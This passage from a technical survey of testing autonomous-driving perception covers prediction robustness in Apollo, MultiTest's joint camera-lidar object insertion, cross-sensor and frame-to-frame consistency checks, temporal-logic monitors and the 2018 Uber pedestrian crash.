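| Shift added (x, y) | Trajectron++, one frame in three | Trajectron++, every frame | Apollo, one frame in three | Apollo, every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.06, +0.02 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
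| −0.03, −0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| −0.34, −0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| −5.90, −3.16 | 7.04 | 5.91 | 2.69 | 0.01 |

Trajectron++ handled ordinary shifts well. When the shift was the same in every frame, the predicted path moved by that amount. A shift in one frame out of three makes a car appear to swerve, but typical shifts of this kind moved the path by only about 10 centimetres. A car in the middle of its lane has 93.5 centimetres between its side and the lane line, so a change this small would rarely matter. The extreme shift of 5.9 metres put the predicted path on the pavement. A shift that large looks more like a badly wrong or mismatched box than the effect of 2-centimetre noise.

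Apollo's results don't follow that pattern. A shift of 6 centimetres in every frame moved the path by 79 centimetres, while a shift of 5.9 metres moved it by 1 centimetre. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that Apollo's predictions varied between simulations. They ran each case 20 times and kept only the runs with matching timing, but they don't report how much two sets of unshifted runs would differ. In the first version, the 6-centimetre shift also moved the end of the path by 21.8 metres along the road. A constant shift doesn't change a car's apparent speed, so variation between simulations is the likelier cause.

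This makes the study's largest figures for Apollo unreliable. Pham and colleagues report that Apollo amplified errors by up to 17.3 times on average over the path and 25.6 times at its end. To get these figures, which are in the second row of the table, they divided the path's movement by the 3-centimetre shift in x and ignored the 9-centimetre shift in y. They also attribute the figures to shifts in every frame, but the figures are for shifts in one frame in three.

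Pham and colleagues also tested Trajectron++ with a simulated missed detection, replacing an object's position in one frame with its position in the previous frame. The end of the predicted path moved by up to 9.77 metres in the worst 1% of cases, and the first version reports an average deviation of 1.82 metres in the x direction over the path. This is a severe test because nuScenes has only two labelled frames per second, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second would appear 5 metres behind its real position. A tracker like Apollo's would instead estimate the car's current position. Repeating an old position also shifts a car along its direction of travel, so the average deviation in x suggests that x often pointed along the road in these scenes. If so, the distance to the lane line is the wrong measure for judging the Trajectron++ results.

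Pham and colleagues also watched Apollo's planning software in the simulated scene. Large prediction errors sometimes made the vehicle stop briefly for no reason, but it then continued on its original path.

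## Inserting the same object into camera and lidar data: MultiTest

SORBET and the other lidar tests described so far edit data from only one kind of sensor. Many driving systems combine lidar with cameras, and adding a car to the lidar scan alone makes the scan inconsistent with the camera image. MultiTest, a tool that Gao and colleagues presented at the 2024 ICSE software engineering conference, inserts the same car into both. They call it the first automated testing tool for perception systems that fuse data from several sensors.

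### Four ways to fuse a camera and a lidar

Early fusion combines the raw or lightly processed data before detection. For example, a system can give each lidar point the colour of the pixel it lands on in the image, then run one network on the coloured points. This takes little memory or computing power, but it is inflexible, and few systems rely on it alone.

Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor and merges their outputs. Developers can replace either detector without redesigning the other.

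Deep fusion runs two networks side by side and mixes their internal features, often at several depths, so that each network can use what the other has extracted.

Weak fusion uses one sensor to narrow the search in the other's data. Typically, a camera detector draws a 2D box, and the system computes its frustum, the pyramid-shaped region of space extending away from the camera through the box. A lidar network then searches only the points inside the frustum.

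### Why both sensors must show the same car

An object's width in pixels is the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's real width, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide is 63 pixels wide at 20 metres and about 32 at 40 metres. Suppose a tester pastes a car 63 pixels wide into the image but puts its lidar points 40 metres away. The car would have to be 3.6 metres wide to match both, so a fused detector that rejects it may be working properly.

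A mismatch in direction is worse. A late-fusion system may get a camera box and a lidar box in different places and assign low confidence to both, because neither detection confirms the other. A weak-fusion system may search a frustum that contains only bare road. The tester would then record a missed car in a scene that could never occur.

Occlusion has to be consistent too, but the tester must calculate it from each sensor's position. In the earlier example of two cars one behind the other, a lidar 1.8 metres above the road sees the top 19 centimetres of the rear car. A camera 1.4 metres above the road is lower than the front car's roof, so it can't see the rear car.

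### Building the scene

MultiTest starts from a camera image and a lidar scan that KITTI's vehicle recorded at the same moment. It randomly picks one of 1,674 computer models of cars. Gao and colleagues took these models from the public collection ShapeNet, leaving out broken models and unusual vehicles such as racing cars.

To find a place for the car, MultiTest runs a segmentation network on the scan and keeps the points labeled as road. It joins these points into a surface and samples positions and headings on that surface. Some earlier tools, including TauLiM, instead fit a plane to the ground, which can include pavements and median strips. MultiTest then draws a box around the new car and rejects the position if any existing lidar points fall inside.

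A virtual lidar with the same beams and field of view as the real one then casts rays at the car and records a point where each ray first hits the surface. This works even where the original pulse went into open sky, whereas SHIFT3D can only move existing points. MultiTest deletes a few of the new points at random, to imitate echoes too weak to register, and adds a little noise to the rest. It also removes the old points that the car now hides.

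For the image, MultiTest converts the car's position from lidar to camera coordinates and renders the car in the graphics program Blender, using the real camera's settings. Another network adjusts the car's colours to suit the light in the photograph. Gao and colleagues don't describe a step for drawing the car's shadow on the road.

MultiTest lets the new car cover another object only if that object's centre is farther from the camera than the car's. This can give the wrong result for long vehicles, because the near end of a bus may hide part of a car even when the centre of the bus is farther away.

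If the new car hides more than 90% of an existing object, MultiTest marks that object "DontCare" and leaves it out of the evaluation. This limit still lets in objects with very few lidar points. In the earlier example of a 64-beam lidar, a car 40 metres away returns 65 points, so one that is 90% hidden would have six or seven left, and missing it would still count as an error. The rule covers only existing objects, and Gao and colleagues describe no similar exclusion for a new car placed almost entirely behind an existing one.

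### The relation and the error score

Let x be the image and scan together, and let g be the true box of the inserted car o, which the tester knows. The relation is

D(x ⊕ o) = D(x) ∪ {g}.

The detector must still report everything it reported before the insertion and must also find the new car, which MetaOD doesn't require. Gao and colleagues compare the two sets of detections by average precision (AP), as Wang and Su do.

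A search then looks for insertions that cause trouble. It gives each scene the score

F = 0.5 M + 0.25 P + 0.25 L,

where

- M adds up 1 − d/d_max over all missed objects, where d is the object's distance and d_max is the lidar's maximum range
- P adds up c × (1 − d/d_max) over all false detections, where c is the detector's confidence
- L is the largest value of 1 − IoU among the remaining boxes.

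If the maximum range is 120 metres, missing a car 12 metres away adds 0.45 to F, and missing one 60 metres away adds 0.25. A false detection at 12 metres with a confidence of 0.8 adds 0.18.

MultiTest calculates F for the original scene, inserts a car, and calculates F again. If F rises, it keeps the car and inserts the next one into the edited scene. In the main experiments, it inserted up to three cars, with up to five tries for each.

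A higher score doesn't always mean a new error. If the IoU of the worst box in a scene drops from 0.85 to 0.80, F rises by 0.0125 and MultiTest keeps the scene, although the box counts as correct at both values.

### The test needs labels

The relation compares two outputs of the same detector, but the published algorithm measures errors against labels. It loads the human labels of the source scene and adds one for each inserted car. Like ObjTest, MultiTest can therefore reveal when the detector misses an existing car both before and after the insertion. But as published, it works only on labelled recordings, and Gao and colleagues took all of theirs from KITTI.

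A tester without labels would have to use D(x) as the reference. The tester would count a box in D(x) as a missed object if no box in the new output overlapped it, and could otherwise keep the score F the same.

Occlusion is harder to handle, because MultiTest needs the positions of the existing objects to determine what the new car may cover. If the detector missed a cyclist in the source image, a label-free version might draw the car over the cyclist, even if the cyclist was nearer. The tester could avoid most such cases by inserting the car only where all the original lidar points in the directions it will cover lie beyond it, with some margin because the camera and lidar are in different places. The source boxes are enough to calculate how much the car hides of the objects behind it, since the relation covers only objects that have a source box.

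### How realistic the scenes are

Gao and colleagues edited 200 KITTI scenes with MultiTest and with several alternatives. They measured how much the edited images (FID) and scans (FRD) differed statistically from real ones, so lower values are better. To measure agreement between the sensors, they projected each inserted car's 3D box into the image and calculated its IoU with the car's 2D box. They call the average IoU "modality consistency".

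| Method | FID (image) | FRD (scan) | Modality consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and paste, random position | 106.1 | 148.2 | 0.31 |
| Cut and paste, position on the road | 107.6 | 115.6 | 0.30 |
| Simulated car, random position | 91.3 | 111.1 | 0.83 |
| MetaOD and TauLiM together | 65.6 | 133.6 | 0.01 |
| MultiTest | 86.9 | 88.9 | 0.82 |

The 0.01 is unsurprising, because MetaOD and TauLiM choose their objects and positions independently of each other. Cut and paste, which copies a real car's pixels and points to a chosen place, is a more informative comparison. It can't turn the picture of the car to match its new heading, and it reaches only about 0.3. MultiTest probably falls short of 1 because a car doesn't fill the corners of its 3D box, so the projected box is larger than the car in the image. Real cars would have the same problem, but the study gives no figure for them.

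MetaOD's images look more realistic by FID, partly because it inserts only one object. With a single car, MultiTest's FID was 62.5.

Sixteen people with at least a master's degree in computer science or software engineering also ranked the results of the four methods on 20 scenes. They preferred MultiTest to both forms of cut and paste and to simulated cars at random positions, but they did not compare its scenes with unedited ones.

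### Errors in five systems

MultiTest tested EPNet (deep fusion), FConv (weak fusion), CLOCs (late fusion), the lidar detector SECOND and the camera detector Cascade R-CNN. The search started from 200 scenes for each system. The table counts only errors with a confidence above 0.5. Results are for 3D boxes, except for Cascade R-CNN, which predicts 2D boxes in the image.

| System | Missed objects | False detections | Localisation errors | Drop in AP (points) |
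|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | 49 | 9 | 11 | 10.3 |
| FConv | 178 | 81 | 86 | 32.3 |
| CLOCs | 153 | 39 | 24 | 22.6 |
| SECOND | 51 | 71 | 21 | 26.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 90 | 4 or fewer | 80 | 30.1 |

Fusing camera and lidar data didn't guarantee fewer errors. SECOND, which uses no camera data, missed about as many objects as EPNet and far fewer than FConv or CLOCs. MultiTest tested only one system of each fusion type, so its results can't show which type is best.

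The counts aren't rates either, since the number of inserted cars differs between systems. In a separate trial with 50 scenes and up to ten tries per car, the search inserted three cars in 60% of scenes for FConv but only 28% for EPNet. EPNet's counts are therefore low partly because it had fewer new cars to detect, although the search inserted fewer because EPNet's score seldom rose.

The original scenes probably contributed few of the missed objects. When Gao and colleagues edited scenes with MetaOD and TauLiM together, no system missed more than 23 objects. We can't tell from the counts whether a detector missed the inserted car or stopped detecting one that was already there. Failing to detect an existing car that is still visible is clearly the detector's fault, but it may miss a computer model pasted into a photograph because of how the model looks.

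Inserting cars without the search also caused many errors, lowering AP for 3D boxes by 9.0 points on average, compared with 22.8 points with the search.

### A 24% gain after retraining

Gao and colleagues made 1,000 test scenes for each system, added 200 of them to the KITTI training data, and retrained the system. On the other 800, average AP rose from 69.1 to 86.2, a gain of about 17 points. Retraining with scenes made without the search raised it to 84.1, so the search accounts for only about two of those points.

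Retraining with 200 extra scenes raised Cascade R-CNN's score on scenes selected for being difficult from 60.2 to 94.9. That is higher than the 90.2 it had scored on the ordinary KITTI benchmark before retraining. It probably learned to recognise rendered cars or the traces of the editing. EPNet, which had lost the least AP in the tests, gained only 5 points for 3D boxes and less than 1 for image boxes. The study reports no scores for the retrained systems on unedited scenes.

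### Agreement between the sensors as a relation

A camera and a lidar that record the same street at the same moment provide two related inputs, so a tester can compare what the camera and lidar models detect without editing the data. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) had heard from a self-driving company that its lidar and camera models sometimes disagreed. Their paper, *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, describes a check that projects each 3D lidar box into the image and raises an alarm if no camera box overlaps it. The check takes 11 lines of code, not counting helper functions.

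Kang and colleagues tried it on nuScenes, inspected 50 alarms at random, and found that a model had made a mistake in 98% of them. We can't infer much about better detectors from this figure, because the camera detector had an mAP of only 10.6 and must have missed many vehicles. They then used the projected lidar boxes as training labels for the camera detector, which raised its mAP to 14.1 with no new human labels. Their check works only from lidar to camera, so it ignores a pedestrian whom the camera detector finds and the lidar detector misses.

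Kang and colleagues state that an alarm means at least one sensor gave a wrong answer. More recently, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. They showed how often the two detectors disagree and that the sensors' limits explain part of the disagreement.

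| Objects | Camera only | Lidar only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.6% | 22.4% | 37.8% | 31.2% |
| Within 10 m | 10.4% | 13.5% | 70.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 11.3% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 7.7% | 26.9% | 30.2% | 35.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 3.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 58.3% |

Of the objects that at least one detector found, 45% were found by only one. A strict agreement test would therefore raise alarms constantly, and it would not detect the 31.2% of objects that both detectors missed.

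The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, since a cone returns few lidar points. The lidar had a bigger advantage behind the vehicle than in front, which Cao and colleagues think is due to the rear camera's wider lens. They found similar differences between pedestrians and cars in the KITTI and Waymo data.

MultiTest's matching rule exaggerates the camera's failures because cameras are poor at estimating distance. The rule requires an IoU above 0.3 as seen from above, so a camera detector that places a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide just 33 centimetres too far away counts as having missed the person. The check by Kang and colleagues compares boxes in the image, where an error in distance hardly matters.

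These results can help a tester decide where to apply the relation. Both detectors found 89% of cars that were within 30 metres and had at least 50 lidar points, so a disagreement about such a car is worth investigating. It is not surprising if the lidar detector misses a cone or pedestrian with fewer than five points. Working out these limits required labels, but applying them does not, because the tester can count the points inside a detected box.

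A disagreement doesn't show which detector is wrong, a problem that *Monitoring of Perception Systems* analyses for comparisons between pairs of outputs. Its conditions for reliably identifying one fault include having at least three possible sources of failure linked by such comparisons, so a camera and a lidar alone don't meet them. A radar could provide a third output to compare.

In a fused system, the tester can also check whether an object that one sensor shows clearly is still detected after fusion. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) gives some reason to expect that it will be. In its example scenes, the fused detector BEVFusion did better with a clean camera and a 90% blocked lidar than with that lidar alone, and a clean lidar made up for a blocked camera. The relation can't apply to every box detected from a single sensor, because fusion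 is also supposed to remove false detections.

While the vehicle is driving, *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares camera and lidar evidence to correct missed and false detections before a separate program checks the planned path.

### Generating both sensors' data with one model

*MObI*, the diffusion model for editing images and scans together, needs only one photograph of the new object and a 3D box for its position, so the tester doesn't need a computer model of the object or a separate renderer. While generating the edited image and scan, the model can use information from each to shape the other, which helps keep them consistent.

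The generated objects aren't exactly where the box specifies. When *MObI* replaced cars with new versions of themselves, BEVFusion's average position error for those cars rose from 15 to 30 centimetres, and its heading error rose from about 1 to 9 degrees. Part of this error may come from the generator, so a tester should use a loose matching rule for the new object.

Changes to the background are a more serious problem for a metamorphic test. *MObI* can alter existing objects that overlap the edited area, and a detector would then be right to change its output for them. MultiTest's renderer does not change the surrounding pixels, so it is safer for tests that check neighbouring objects.

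### Vehicles that share their sensor data

The same consistency is needed when vehicles share lidar data. CooTest, by Guo and colleagues, covers faulty communication as well as simulated weather. Corrupting the shared data lowered AP by 16% to 20%, depending on how the corruption spread. Delays of up to 300 milliseconds lowered it by 8%, and errors in the vehicles' relative positions by 2%.

CooTest's rule that detections must stay the same is too strict when messages are delayed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 6 metres in 300 milliseconds, so if only the other vehicle can see it, the shared data shows it in the wrong place. If the ego vehicle can also see the car, a late message should not cause it to lose the detection. Guo and colleagues call such a loss a "misleading cooperation error".

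CooTest doesn't add or remove objects, but its successor, V2XGen, does both in every vehicle's scan at once (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*). To insert a car, V2XGen converts the car's position into each vehicle's coordinates and casts rays from each lidar to work out separately what is visible to each one. It can also move, turn or resize a car.

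V2XGen's search favours scenes in which the ego vehicle has a poor view of a car, another vehicle sees it well, and the cooperative system still misses it. On V2V4Real, the error rate for objects partly hidden from the ego vehicle was 31% to 45% in these scenes, compared with 16% to 27% in scenes chosen at random. Like MultiTest, V2XGen loads human labels for the source scenes.

Unlike MultiTest, V2XGen also discards an edited scene unless at least one vehicle's own detector finds the inserted or altered car. If the cooperative system then misses the car, the tester knows that one vehicle's data was enough to detect it. MultiTest could do the same by running a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on each inserted car. The drawback is that the test would then exclude any car that both detectors miss.

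## Consistency of detections from frame to frame

The agreement check by Kang and colleagues compares two sensors at the same moment. A tester can also compare one sensor's output at two successive moments, because a car plainly visible in one video frame should still be there in the next. The next frame serves as the follow-up input. Since the tester doesn't paste, render or simulate anything, an unrealistic edit can't explain a violation.

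### The next frame as the follow-up input

Write x_t for frame t of a video and D(x_t) for the detections in it. Take any box b in D(x_t) whose object stays in view and isn't hidden in the next frame. The relation requires a box b′ in D(x_{t+1}) such that

IoU(p(b), b′) ≥ τ and class(b′) = class(b),

where p moves b to the place where the object should be by then, and τ is the matching threshold.

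This resembles the relation for flips and shifts, D(T(x)) = g(D(x)), with p in place of g. The g for a flip follows exactly from geometry, but p is only an estimate because the tester doesn't know what other road users will do.

The simplest choice of p leaves the box where it was. If a pedestrian 50 centimetres wide walks across the road at 1.4 metres per second and the camera takes ten frames a second, the pedestrian moves 14 centimetres between frames. The IoU of the two boxes is then 36/64, or 0.56, which passes a threshold of 0.5. At two frames a second, the rate at which nuScenes labels frames, the pedestrian moves 70 centimetres and the boxes don't overlap at all.

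A turning vehicle causes larger shifts. If the focal length is 700 pixels and the vehicle turns at 20 degrees per second, objects near the middle of the image shift by about 24 pixels between frames, while a pedestrian 20 metres away is only about 18 pixels wide. The tester therefore has to correct for the ego vehicle's motion, and preferably estimate each object's speed from earlier frames.

The exceptions for hidden and departing objects are harder to apply without labels. A tester can ignore boxes near the edge of the image and boxes that a nearer object is about to cover. But if the detector missed a van that drove in front of a cyclist, the cyclist's disappearance will look like a missed detection.

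A flicker rule avoids most of these problems by using three frames. It raises an alarm if an object is present, then absent, then present again. In symbols, a box b in D(x_{t−1}) and a box b″ in D(x_{t+1}) belong to the same object, but no box in D(x_t) matches (b + b″)/2, the box halfway between them. An object that comes back so soon probably never left the view, so the main explanation other than a detector error is that something briefly hid it. The tester also doesn't have to predict the object's position, because it can be estimated from the frames on either side. Linking b to b″ needs a looser threshold, however, because the pedestrian in the example moves 28 centimetres between those two frames and the IoU is only 0.28.

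The flicker rule looks for an object that is present, then absent, then present again, so it misses an object that disappears for good. The opposite pattern (absent, present, absent) is probably a false detection, because a real pedestrian is rarely visible for only a tenth of a second.

### Unedited video from Apollo's camera

*In-Place Metamorphic Testing and Exploration* (2022), by Zhou and three other researchers, applied this idea to Apollo's camera module. The in-place method treats each frame as a test case and checks relations between frames of the same video, whereas earlier metamorphic tests of video had usually created a second video and compared the two outputs. The method found previously unreported failures, including missed and wrongly detected objects.

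Because the method leaves every frame unchanged, it can also check for errors while the vehicle is driving. *MarMot* (2023) likewise uses metamorphic relations to monitor driving systems as they run.

### Brightening part of the image

In 2023, Zhang, Towey and colleagues reported in *Metamorphic testing harness for the Baidu Apollo perception-camera module* that brightening one region of a street image could change which obstacles Apollo found. They tested the YOLO detector that Apollo used before version 7.0. Zhang describes the experiments in detail in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Validating Autonomous Driving*.

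The test divides an image in two with a horizontal or vertical line. The tester brightens one part and leaves unchanged the part containing the obstacles already detected. The relation requires the detector to find the same obstacles as before. In a second relation, the brightness stays fixed and the dividing line moves, again without touching the obstacles' boxes.

A program first compares the number of obstacles in the two outputs, and any difference counts as a violation. If the numbers are equal, it cuts out each detected obstacle and measures how similar the cut-outs look. An obstacle whose best match scores below 0.8 out of 1 also counts as a violation. This catches some violations that a plain count like Zhou and Sun's would miss. But the comparison ignores position, so the program could pair two different cars that look alike. Matching by IoU would be simpler, because nothing in the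 image has moved.

Zhang tested more than 2,000 images, using 20 ways of dividing the image and ten levels of brightness. Most violations occurred when the dividing line ran close to an obstacle. In one example, the detector no longer detected a pedestrian whose pixels had not changed.

Zhang then picked the ten divisions that caused the most violations and tested them on another 1,000 altered images. The violation rate was highest when the brightened region covered the top 61% to 65% of the image, and it was above 40% for most of these divisions. These rates don't apply to brightness changes in general, because Zhang had selected the divisions for their violations. If the test used all ten brightness levels with each division, the 1,000 images came from only ten source frames, all from the same recording. The peak at 61% to 65% may therefore only reflect where the cars were in those frames.

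The amount of extra light made little difference, as all ten levels accounted for similar shares of the violations. The lost obstacles may already have been close to the detector's confidence cut-off, or the detector may react to the straight edge between the bright and dark regions. A tester could check the second explanation by making the brightness fade out gradually. Like Zhou and Sun, Zhang reports no repeated runs on unaltered images as a control.

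The argument for the relation also needs correcting. Zhang argues that changes outside an obstacle's grid cells shouldn't affect its detection, because YOLO divides an image into a grid and makes predictions for each cell. But each prediction depends on a much wider area of the image, as in Apollo's lidar network. As support, Zhang shows an obstacle that was no longer detected after the brightening but was detected again when the dividing line moved closer to it. That example suggests that nearby pixels do affect the detector, and erratically. The relation is still reasonable, because a brighter sky doesn't remove a pedestrian from the road. However, a real camera would probably respond to a brighter sky by shortening its exposure, which would darken the road.

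### Seven frames in a row

Zhang also applied the brightness test to successive frames. The table shows the number of obstacles that Apollo detected in seven frames from one second of driving.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Partly brightened | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Zhang counts frames 1 to 4 as violations because the original count was steady in those frames. Frame 6 also differs, but Zhang excludes it because Apollo's output for the original frames had already become unstable. This exclusion is cautious, since the brightness relation compares two versions of the same frame and so applies to frame 6 as well.

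Failing to detect an obstacle for several frames matters because Apollo's tracker drops the obstacle after three successive misses. In a simulated run reported in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Apollo lost a pedestrian for a few frames, planned a path without accounting for the person, and hit them.

The counts in the table don't show whether the brightening would make the tracker drop anything. After brightening, the obstacle count is one lower in frames 1 and 2 but one higher in frame 3. The missing obstacle may have come back in frame 3 along with a false detection, or it may have stayed missing while two false detections appeared. Only matching the boxes from frame to frame would show which happened.

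The original row is suspicious even without brightening. At least two obstacles disappeared between frames 4 and 5, and at least three appeared over the next two frames. Some of them may have actually left or entered the view, but those are many changes for a fraction of a second. The in-place method is designed to detect sequences like this one.

### Turning flicker into training data

Kang and colleagues noticed flicker while building software to analyse video. Such software often uses detectors trained on COCO's still photographs, so the detectors were never trained to be consistent over time. In one example, the detector SSD finds a car in the first and third of three successive frames but misses it in the second.

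They check for this with an assertion, a short function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious the problem seems. For flicker, the score can be the number of objects that vanish and come back. They wrote assertions for four applications, including driving and the analysis of heart recordings, and found that 88% to 100% of each assertion's alarms pointed to real errors. The model had made many of these errors with high confidence, so a test that checks only uncertain outputs would have missed them.

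The frames around a flicker also show roughly where the missing box should be. If the left edge of a car is at pixel 100 in the first frame and pixel 108 in the third, it was probably near pixel 104 in the second. Kang and colleagues fill in the missing box this way and use it as a training label. Across their applications, training on labels derived from assertions, without new human labels, improved the models by up to 46% in relative terms. A relative gain can look large when a model starts from a low score, as their nuScenes camera detector did.

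*Failing to Learn* (2017) uses a second model to filter out the false alarms. It treats a difference between the detections in two similar images as a possible missed object, and trains a classifier to decide which of these candidates are real misses. The two images can be successive frames or the left and right images from a stereo camera. The classifier was trained only on synthetic images, but it identified missed objects in KITTI's real videos with an AP of 0.94 out of 1. This score measures only how well the classifier sorts the candidates, so it excludes objects that the detector missed in both images.

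The stereo comparison doesn't require predicting movement, because both cameras take their pictures at the same moment. The tester can calculate how far a car should shift between the two images from its distance. If the cameras are half a metre apart and have a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 20 metres away appears 17.5 pixels further left in the right-hand image. But the two views are so similar that the detector will often make the same mistake in both.

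### Writing the requirement in temporal logic

A requirement such as "no relevant object may vanish between frames" does not define "relevant" or "vanish". Temporal logics let engineers write such rules precisely enough for a program to check. Older temporal logics, such as signal temporal logic, work well for a fixed set of signals like speed and steering angle, but a detector's output is harder to describe this way because the number of objects changes from frame to frame.

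Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), introduced in 2018, solves this by adding statements about every object in a frame, or about the existence of at least one. A formula can refer to an object's identity, class and confidence. It can also "freeze" a frame by storing its time, so that it can compare that frame with another. An extension, STQL, adds the position and area of the boxes. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) combines TQTL with a spatial logic in a more expressive language, STPL. Engineers can use STPL to state requirements and to compare detectors on the same recording.

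Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, describe a program that checks STQL formulas frame by frame while a system runs. They connected it to the driving simulator CARLA, the detector YOLO and the tracker SORT, which is meant to give each detected object an identity number that stays the same over time. They tried it on two simulated scenes, one with a cyclist crossing a dark road and one with a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out.

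Their first formula concerns consistent detection. Write P_t(i) for the confidence of object i in frame t. For every object i in the frame,

if P_t(i) > 0.8 and i is far from the image margins, then i was in frame t−1 with P_{t−1}(i) > 0.7.

The gap between 0.8 and 0.7 keeps a tiny change in a score from setting off an alarm.

The formula checks earlier frames, so it is violated when a lost object returns, and it does not detect a car that vanishes and never comes back. It is also violated when a car emerges from behind a lorry in the middle of the image, even though the detector was right not to report the car earlier. Because the formula relies on SORT's identity numbers, it is violated if SORT gives a car a new number by mistake, even when YOLO found the car in both frames.

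The second formula, for smooth movement, is supposed to require that at least 30% of an object's current box overlaps its previous box. A box that moves sideways without changing size can therefore shift by up to 70% of its width. The measure divides the overlap by the current area only, so growing and shrinking affect it differently. A box that suddenly shrinks inside its old outline has an overlap of 100%, while one that doubles in width and height around the same centre has an overlap of 25% and fails.

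As printed, however, the second formula has a logical error. It requires only that the previous frame contain some object j such that, *if* j is the same object as i, their boxes overlap enough. Any unrelated object makes the "if" part false and the whole statement true. One parked car in the previous frame is therefore enough to satisfy the formula, however far a pedestrian's box has jumped. Changing "some object j" to "every object j" would fix this, and the formula would still hold for objects that have just appeared.

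Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the speed of the checks but don't report how often YOLO or SORT violated them. Each check took about 7 microseconds with two objects in the frame and 0.5 to 0.6 milliseconds with ten, which is easily fast enough for a moving vehicle. But going from five to ten objects multiplied the time by about 27 for one formula and 39 for the other, and an average nuScenes frame has 27 labelled vehicles and pedestrians.

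### The Uber crash and the pedestrian's changing class

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, after dark. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away. It then tracked her until the crash but kept changing how it classified her.

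| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
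| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The first detection came from the radar and the later classifications from the lidar. She becomes visible in the car's camera video only about two seconds before the impact.

The changes of class did harm because of how Uber's software predicted movement. It combined an object's earlier positions with a goal that depended on the object's class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the object's positions from before the change. An object of class "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

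A tracker needs a history of positions to measure a pedestrian's speed accurately. If each measured position can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, a speed calculated from two lidar sweeps a tenth of a second apart can be wrong by 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. If the sweeps are a full second apart, the error is at most 0.2 metres per second. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, its software repeatedly discarded the history that would have shown her walking steadily towards the car's lane.

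The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to steer around her. It then waited one second before braking, a delay that Uber had added to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles (63 kilometres) per hour.

This sequence would have passed a relation that checks only for presence, because the software detected some object at her position throughout, but it would have repeatedly failed one that requires the class to stay the same. A distant "other" may become recognisable as a bicycle as the car gets closer, so a tester could allow a change from "other" to a specific class but not the reverse. The sequence would still have failed, because the software went back to "other" several times.

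Class consistency alone wouldn't have prevented the crash, though. Even when the class stayed the same long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version of the software from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It began braking more than 4 seconds before that time and avoided the collision. The simulation tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped by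 itself.

### Testing the tracker

The Uber software had detected an object in the right place, and the error was partly in how it handled the object over time. Testers therefore need metamorphic relations for the tracker as well as the detector. Guo and colleagues cite two studies on testing trackers, *Towards the Robustness of Multiple Object Tracking Systems* (2022) and *TrackTest*, which generates trajectories and prioritizes them for testing.

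A tracker's identity numbers are arbitrary, so the same cyclist can be number 4 in one run and number 9 in another without any error. When comparing two runs, the tester should therefore compare the links between boxes instead of the numbers. If two boxes in different frames belong to the same track in the source run, they should also belong to the same track in the follow-up run.

One follow-up input is the same video played backwards. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* mentions this relation for object recognition, where the same objects should be found in either direction. A detector that handles each frame separately satisfies it automatically, apart from run-to-run variation. The relation is more useful for testing a tracker, because the frames arrive in the opposite order. A tracker needs a few frames to start a track, so disagreement near both ends of the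 video is expected and isn't a fault. The results can also legitimately differ if the tracker has learned how cars normally move, because moving cars appear to drive backwards in the reversed video.

A tester can also leave out every second frame. The tracker should still link the boxes in the remaining frames, as long as the objects don't move too far from one frame to the next.

Testers can check the tracker separately from the detector by recording the detector's output, deleting one pedestrian's box from a few successive frames, and running only the tracker on the result. Apollo's tracker drops a track after three frames without a detection, so the pedestrian's track should survive one or two missing boxes.

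Identity swaps need a separate check because relations on presence and class do not detect them. Suppose two pedestrians walk past each other in opposite directions, each at 1.4 metres per second, and the tracker exchanges their identities as they pass. Both people are still detected in the right places with the correct class, but each track now seems to reverse direction between two frames. A limit on acceleration would catch the swap, because a change of 2.8 metres per second in a tenth of a second is almost three times the acceleration of gravity.

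### Errors that look consistent

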